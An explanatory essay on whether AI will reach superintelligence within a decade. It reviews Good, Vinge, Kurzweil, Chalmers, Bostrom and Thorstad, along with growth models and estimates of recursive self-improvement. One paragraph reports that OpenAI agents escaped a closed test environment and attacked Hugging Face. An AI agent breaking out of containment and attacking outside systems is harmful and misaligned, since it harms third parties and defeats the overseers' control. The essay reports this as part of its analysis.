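# Will AI reach superintelligence within a decade? The singularity thesis and the digital-optimist reply

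## What the singularity thesis and the optimist reply each claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself so quickly that it leaves human intelligence far behind. The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades it interested mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers, but by 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were describing it as already under way. The singularity thesis is that AI able to improve AI will soon set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence and leave people far behind within about a decade. Digital optimists reply that advanced AI matters most for its power to end disease and poverty, and some expect it to do so without runaway growth in intelligence.

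### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would also be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some collections of Good's sayings leave out. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

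The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have since rebuilt this argument, and another philosopher, David Thorstad, has attacked it. Good's version doesn't specify how much better each machine is than its designer or how long the next one takes to build, so the date he predicted was a separate judgement.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the singularity thesis its name and a narrower range of dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. AI was only one of the routes he described. Computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge their thinking with machines, or biologists might improve the brain.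 Vinge did not claim to have used the word "singularity" first. He quoted a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had talked of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

The best-known date for the singularity is 2045, proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that people expect change at the pace they are used to, while technology improves exponentially. He estimated that the pace doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the 2005 rate would take only 25 years. In a Q&A about the book, he expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles. He predicted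 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, could find no reason for a multiple of a billion to mark any particular event, and thought Kurzweil's predictions for the early 2030s already sounded disruptive enough. In a later interview with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil kept his 2045 date, but thought a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, the year he had predicted. To pass the test, a machine must pass for a human in typed conversation.

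### Three meanings of one word

"Singularity" has so many meanings that some critics want to drop the word, and *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) found several of them in Vinge's essay alone. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up a mathematical idea, an idea about the limits of prediction, and a loose term for very rapid change.

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it becomes infinite. Suppose something of size x grows at the rate x^p. The philosopher Toby Ord explains that if p = 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long and the total is finite at every date. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the total becomes infinite at a definite date. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two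 years. Small differences in p therefore matter a great deal. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. The fit had some basis in the data. Yakovenko reanalysed them in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth did become hyperbolic around 1700, with infinity due in 2030. But population growth slowed in the 1960s, as Alexander (2019) recounts in *1960*, and the curve no longer fit. If a model of something physical reaches infinity on a given date, the model must fail before then. Kurzweil, for one, wrote that growth rates would stay finite and only look vertical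 to people without enhanced brains.

Vinge himself defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...", because people cannot foresee what a much cleverer mind will do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level, although you could still have bet on it to win. Anyone who applies Vinge's definition strictly cannot promise anything about what follows the Singularity, but few people apply it that strictly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, read the definition to an audience of economists and bankers in October 2026, and in the same speech he forecast faster science, better health and great wealth. He published the speech as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

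The loose sense of "singularity" is now the most common. The leaders of the payments company Stripe told shareholders in August 2026 that they had dated the singularity to 1 January, citing a jump in trends such as the creation of new firms. *The silicon god delusion* quotes the letter and criticises it harshly. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's description of a gradual transformation in which each new ability becomes routine. Such statements can be true even if no machine meets Good's definition. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) gathered several of them, and also reported that people in the laboratories still chose the research goals, checked the results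 and oversaw the computing centres.

These senses do not combine into one theory. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Extending that trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts Good, whose machines would speed up the trend.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

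Current AI systems, usually called models, are programs that developers train rather than write line by line. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its output fits a vast stock of examples, then adjust them further by rewarding good performance on tasks. This takes compute, the computing power that developers also need to run finished models and test research ideas. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An AI agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, for example by writing and running programs or operating other software, whereas a simple chatbot only replies.

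The singularity thesis joins five claims about such systems:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. This loop is strong enough to accelerate, so that each round of improvement brings the next one sooner or makes it larger.
3. The loop continues far past human level before it meets a limit.
4. All of this happens within about ten years, by the mid-2030s.
5. The result is superintelligence: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, not only in some.

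People who argue about the singularity often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it proved the next. Clark told his audience that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. That is good evidence that AI does part of the work of building AI, which is all that the weak form of recursive self-improvement requires. But it doesn't show whether the models themselves improve any faster. Research takes more than code, and a team that produces ten times as much code may still have to wait for compute.

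Yudkowsky compared the loop of AI improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The loop grows only if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and then the process dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until something stops it. AI would be improving AI in both cases, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart in the early rounds.

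A period of acceleration also doesn't show how far the acceleration will go. In world population, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, and growth sped up for some 250 years before the loop stopped. Alexander suggests that AI might restart it, since money can buy artificial researchers. Even then, progress might not go far past human level. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" form, which is a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. A feedback loop in AI research might therefore produce vast numbers of fast, tireless, roughly human-level researchers and then stall, which would change the world a good deal but would not be what Good described.

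When superintelligence will arrive is also a separate question from whether the mechanism is sound, and the answer to either is only weak evidence about the other. Among the idea's founders, Good believed in the mechanism but predicted a date that was at least 25 years too early. Vinge's predicted window is open until 2030. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is about ten years too late for the thesis, although the publisher's text for his sequel has AI becoming superintelligent "during the 2030s", which may or may not be soon enough.

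Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that surpasses humans at *all* intellectual activities, which is easy to overlook because AI is already so strong at some of them. In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk wrote, in a remark that Axios quoted, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true. Clark told his audience that people had used AI systems to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carries a million-dollar prize, and that in many cases the core insights came from the AI. But the second sentence does not follow from the first if "singularity" means Good's explosion. Success at proofs is weak evidence about medicine, because mathematicians can check a proof at their desks or by computer, whereas a doctor needs patients and time to find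 out whether a treatment works. Superintelligence could also come about without a loop, if human researchers built it by ordinary means.

Some of the most alarming news doesn't bear on any of the five. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the agents were pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. He may well be right, but he and those he was answering were arguing about control. An agent can escape a test without making its successor more intelligent, and an intelligence explosion could happen even under perfect supervision.

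### The optimists, and those who expect neither

"Digital optimist" is a convenient label for people who think advanced AI will mainly bring large benefits, above all against disease and poverty. There is no movement of that name, and these people would disagree with one another about many other things. Their optimism is compatible with the singularity thesis, and some of them hold both views.

For Kurzweil, Altman and Clark, cures and wealth depend on rapid growth in machine intelligence. Kurzweil is the clearest example. He expects self-improving machines to arrive together with microscopic robots in the bloodstream, the defeat of most major diseases, and manufacturing so cheap that poverty disappears, though he also warns that the same biotechnology could let a terrorist build a virus. Altman, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome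 for the world". Clark is more guarded, warning of potentially great peril and tying the benefits to foresight and restraint. Evidence against an intelligence explosion would therefore also count against much of what all three promise, or at least against its arriving soon.

Other optimists expect large benefits at the pace that laboratories, clinical trials and institutions allow. Their case requires AI to be useful, and it can hold even if every claim in the list after the first is false. It must account for bottlenecks, which are steps that more intelligence cannot speed up. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how intelligent the AI that designed the drug. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who prefers the phrase "the AI exponential" to "singularity", expects very rapid progress but allows for such delays in his essay on AI and disease. Axios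 noted that even a rapid explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because firms must reorganise their work and governments must acquire expertise.

In 1993, Vinge imagined something close to this slower future as the outcome if he was wrong. Hardware would level off, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would enjoy what looked like a golden age, with very powerful machines and no runaway. He added that it would also be the end of progress, and elsewhere in the essay he dismissed a future without superhuman minds as "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A patient optimist would welcome the riches and dispute only the claim that they would never be properly absorbed.

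A third group expects neither runaway machine intelligence nor a swift end to disease and poverty, for various reasons. Some, like the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, whose arguments Vinge acknowledged, doubt that a computer can have a mind. Others expect each advance to require more resources than the last. Still others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Gordon Moore, whose law singularity forecasters often cite, also did not believe in the singularity.

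## The philosophical argument for an explosion and its critics

Good never specified how much better each machine would be than its designer, and philosophers have argued about this ever since. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Nick Bostrom (2014) offered a simple equation in his book *Superintelligence*. David Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest reply to both in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that neither gave good reason to expect the growth they described.

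### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained that Chalmers had refused to define any of these terms in a talk, but the paper does define them. The argument runs:

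1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers kept the term narrow because the conclusion would be trivial if "defeater" covered everything that might prevent a singularity.

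He had two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so a close enough simulation of it should be intelligent. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. He pointed out that human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because having better sex does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This part of the argument still holds up, since today's models come from machine learning.

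Good's reasoning comes in at the third premise. If each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. This is Chalmers's own example of how the argument could fail. To rule it out, he needed what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever a machine is more intelligent by some proportion, it is also better at designing intelligent machines by a matching proportion. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He thought an opponent's most promising move was to deny it. Twenty-six commentaries on the paper followed, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had concentrated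 on this point.

His own evidence for the thesis was brief. Even among humans, he wrote, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. He argued that even if returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

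Chalmers's time spans were much longer than a decade. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than half. The paper therefore doesn't support the date in predictions of a singularity by the mid-2030s.

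### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom divided the problem into two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Then:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Once a system does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence (I). If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to I². Thorstad reports a worked example from Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a case where human designers keep contributing alongside the machine. Bostrom considered it highly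 likely that the real transition would take between minutes and a few years.

The equation is close to a definition, and few people would dispute it. People disagree about whether recalcitrance falls, stays level or rises as AI improves.

### How much evidence does the claim need?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. As he states the hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. For the same increase to happen within a decade, intelligence would have to double every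 year.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had taken a similar position in 2016, accepting that machines might surpass people but doubting that their intelligence would then grow explosively. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined Walsh's six arguments and leaned towards expecting a singularity, but allowed that Walsh might be right.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such growth is very unusual, so the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it. Rapid growth often levels off, as with world population, which the United Nations now expects to flatten at around 11 billion. Some of his critics think he has chosen the wrong comparison. A commenter on the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argued that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, so predicting more of it is hardly extraordinary. But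 population growth was also hyperbolic before it slowed.

A high burden of proof seems right for the hypothesis as Thorstad states it, but it is harder to justify for a shorter burst of growth. Another commenter asked why growth had to be sustained, when a few days might be enough to put machines ahead of people. A reply in the thread said that a short acceleration would resemble population growth since 1800, "impressive but hardly a discontinuity". That comparison doesn't settle much, because if machines overtook people in every kind of thinking, the consequences could be enormous even if the machines were only a few times better.

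Those who confidently deny the singularity hypothesis also bear the burden of proof. Thorstad writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", but most of his paper argues for the weaker claim that defenders of the hypothesis have not made their case.

### Do harder problems defeat more researchers?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

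Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived only because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

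The eighteenfold fall that Thorstad uses against an explosion is compatible with one. It took 43 years, and chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, or once every two years. Each doubling therefore needed only about 15% more research effort than the one before. Human research staffs grow slowly, and the industry had to spend more and more to keep up the same pace. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, every doubling of capacity would also double the workforce. Since the work would become only 15% harder each time, each doubling would take a little more than half as long as the last.

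This arithmetic assumes that the programs do all the work, including whatever it takes to build new chip factories, and that twice as many programs do twice as much research. It also uses a figure for chips, which doesn't give us the figure for AI software, where a loop would probably begin. But the example does show that diminishing returns alone cannot settle whether an explosion would happen. Commenters on the forum made the same point, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

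Computers have helped design better computers for decades. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding cites the writer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design faster processors, which then do more of the design work. The result has been steady growth and no explosion. This is good evidence against the idea that any such loop must cause an explosion. It is weaker evidence about full automation, since Intel still needed hundreds of people for each chip and couldn't double their number whenever its processors improved.

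The two sides have also argued about the growing workforce. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, is the main academic reply to Thorstad. When they announced it online, a reader objected that running two copies of an AI is nothing like hiring two people, because the copies have the same training and the same ideas. The reply used the example of a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company hiring ordinary engineers would have to settle for weaker candidates as it hired more. The reader accepted that a few Avas would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but thought a whole company of them would be a "groupthink factory".

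Both may be right about different numbers of copies. In the chip example, though, a doubled workforce would need to do only 15% more useful research to keep up the pace, so it could do so even if the Avas often duplicated one another's mistakes. Such duplication would matter far more if each improvement were much harder than the last.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, so the whole can never become more than ten times faster. Self-improving AI would need minerals, factories and power stations as well as ideas, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

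The bottleneck objection is serious for an explosion lasting days, but less so for one lasting years, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Thorstad goes too far when he concludes that a single bottleneck "would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion". His example only limits the speed-up, and the limit depends on how much of the work can't be automated. If that share were one-hundredth, the limit would be a hundredfold.

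The laws of physics set limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing them more tightly causes overheating, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics must stop the process at some point, but thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring the human brain close to the limit. Neither man estimates how far above the brain the limit lies, and without an estimate we can infer little about the next ten years from the fact that growth must eventually stop.

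### Are performance scores a fair measure?

Thorstad's last general reason for doubt is that better hardware may not bring equally large gains in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, performance improved only linearly while the computing power used rose exponentially. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which few people would believe.

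Whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning. A player with a 400-point lead is about a ten-to-one favourite, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred-to-one favourite. So if a program's rating climbs steadily, its odds of beating any fixed opponent grow exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that the same growth can look exponential on one measure and ordinary on another. Chalmers admitted that his own argument also depends on the scale. For any intelligence scale on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

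Tests with a maximum score can also make progress appear to slow, because gains must shrink as models approach the top, whatever is happening to their abilities. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that returns are diminishing because annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi also argues against an explosion on the grounds that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. But for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research, so there was no self-improvement loop to observe.

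Objecting to Elo does not answer Thorstad's challenge. He invites the defenders to name a measure that does show consistent exponential growth, and to explain why a machine that scores a thousand times higher on it would have anything like godlike powers.

### The evidence from Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad's objections to the specific evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered are stronger than his general case. Chalmers's example of Turing gives almost no reason to believe the proportionality thesis, though the thesis may still be true. It is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Thorstad grants that early research can bring constant or rising returns, but one early success cannot show that they continue through dozens of generations. Design ability is also different from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have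 been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate his example purely in terms of design ability, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

Bostrom also proposed that engineers might simplify the first simulated brain to make it run faster, train a system on the entire Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these steps plausible but not sufficient for an explosion. Developers have since trained models on vast amounts of text with enormous compute, and the models became much better without leaping straight to superintelligence, as Thorstad would have expected. Bostrom also suggested that one software insight might be enough, or that AI might cross a threshold of general reasoning and then use that reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad replies that both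 ideas restate the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence. That seems fair for the single insight, but researchers can at least look for the threshold.

Bostrom based his case for falling recalcitrance on history. He supposed that a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he considered roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, each larger in absolute terms than the last, then recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, as 1/I. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, as Bloom and colleagues found, and that growth in the number of transistors is not the same as growth in intelligence.

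The objection about effort is weaker than he thinks. Each doubling of chip capacity took about 15% more effort but added twice as many transistors as the one before, so the effort per extra transistor still fell steeply. The other objection is more serious. Unless intelligence rises in step with hardware, the history of chips cannot show that intelligence is becoming easier to improve, and Bostrom gave no independent reason to think it does.

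### What the defenders keep

After these criticisms, defenders have mostly retreated to a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, but that the arguments for it are much better and the objections much less compelling. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

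Thorstad's paper does not refute that smaller claim. His arguments apply mainly to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he set aside weaker economic versions of the hypothesis as contentious but worth serious consideration. But the smaller claim is not the singularity thesis. A model could become dangerous by getting much better at breaking into computers, for instance, without coming close to exceeding people in virtually every domain.

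### What argument can settle without measurement

Argument alone can show that neither a feedback loop nor diminishing returns settles whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work, which can't be determined without evidence. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a faster-than-exponential period would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time it takes to produce the next system.

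Chalmers suggested making the question easier to measure by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only some ability that helps its possessor build systems with more of the same ability. His example is programming, which researchers can test far more easily than intelligence in general. If programming ability increases itself in this way, it will explode unless something prevents it, and so will any other ability that rises with it.

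Chalmers considered it a wide-open question whether an intelligence explosion would raise other abilities as well. He thought gains in science more plausible than gains in happiness. Optimists who expect an explosion to end disease and poverty must assume that it would also bring gains in medicine and economic development.

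## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Several recent models of AI improving AI adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain growth in human technology. In the equation, a growing number of researchers speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of their work slows it. People who argue about an intelligence explosion disagree about which numbers to put into the equation and whether the quantity it describes is intelligence at all, but few object to the equation itself.

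### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let L be the amount of research labour. Jones's equation is then:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. If λ is 0.5, they do only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them make the same discovery or get in one another's way. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

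Companies can hire people only so fast. But if AI can do all the research, the labour supply is the compute available for running AI researchers (C) multiplied by their efficiency (A). Ord shows what follows from substituting C × A for L. With compute fixed, the equation becomes:

rate of change of A = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Here k combines the constants. Under this growth rule, which is behind the mathematical sense of "singularity", A grows exponentially if p is 1 and hyperbolically if p is above 1. Which of these happens depends on whether λ is larger than β, that is, whether the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away.

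People who try to measure this usually report a different number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model, r = λ ÷ β, so r and p are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. The two numbers are otherwise different, and they are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p. If λ is 1, an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5. If λ is 0.5, the same r gives a p of only 1.25, so duplicated effort can slow an explosion even when it can't prevent one.

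### Three years or twenty

Suppose that compute is fixed, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of A takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and twenty about a million times.

| p | r (if λ = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
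|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years |

Whether a decade is enough therefore depends on small differences in p. A millionfold gain takes seven years if p is 1.2 and a century if p is 0.8. To judge which value is closer to the truth, a forecaster would have to know the difference between λ and β to within a few tenths.

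The starting speed matters too. If the first doubling took a month, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long, and even at p = 0.8 the software would become a thousand times more efficient in about 20 months. Progress would slow throughout, so this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it would still seem fast to people living through it.

### Forethought's estimates of r

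In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate r. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes less, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The dividing line between these cases is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the one before.

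Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch did this for image recognition, where software efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain would take about 25 years at the low end of that range and about 3 years at the high end.

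In other fields, Epoch's central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how much data AI needs when it learns by trial and reward, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Efficiency had typically improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of around 4, although they advise particular caution about that figure. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Bloom's data on chips, in which each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last, give roughly the same value.

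Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate of r because the image recognition data leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, as well as software that can do new things instead of doing old things more efficiently. Correcting for each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, which brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But they lowered it because compute had grown throughout the period, which let researchers run more and larger experiments and try methods at previously unexplored scales. They estimated that without this growth, r would be about 0.5 to 2.

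So their final range includes values above and below 1. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to decide the outcome. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge a mismatch in the image recognition data. Epoch measured how much compute developers needed to train a system to a given standard, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute a finished system needs to run. Reducing the compute needed for training helps only indirectly, for instance by letting developers train a larger and more capable model. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if compute stayed fixed and nobody stepped in to prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

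Their case for rapid progress depends less on r than it first appears. In 2025 they estimated that the software behind language models was becoming twice as efficient about every six months. Once a leading model was trained, the compute used to train it could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that a workforce of this size might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the doubling time started at one month, an r of 0.7 would still produce a roughly thirtyfold improvement within the first year, which they thought roughly comparable to recent annual progress from software and hardware combined. With an r of 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

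But the first AI able to do the whole job might be very expensive to run. If it needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. So the starting speed is as uncertain as r, and it could be much lower than Eth and Davidson's guess.

Such an explosion would end when there was nothing left to improve on fixed hardware and r fell to zero. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, see no reason why that point should lie just above human level. People differ widely in ability, and a human brain seems to learn with far less computation than developers will probably use to train the first automated researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent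 rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

If automated researchers multiply while the supply of compute stays fixed, they may have to wait for machines to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how well research labor and compute can substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing experiments, for example because researchers choose and design the ones they do run better. If σ is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping.

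Whitfill and Wu showed that an explosion with fixed compute is possible only under two conditions. Labour must substitute for compute well enough that σ is above 1, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the familiar requirement that p be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

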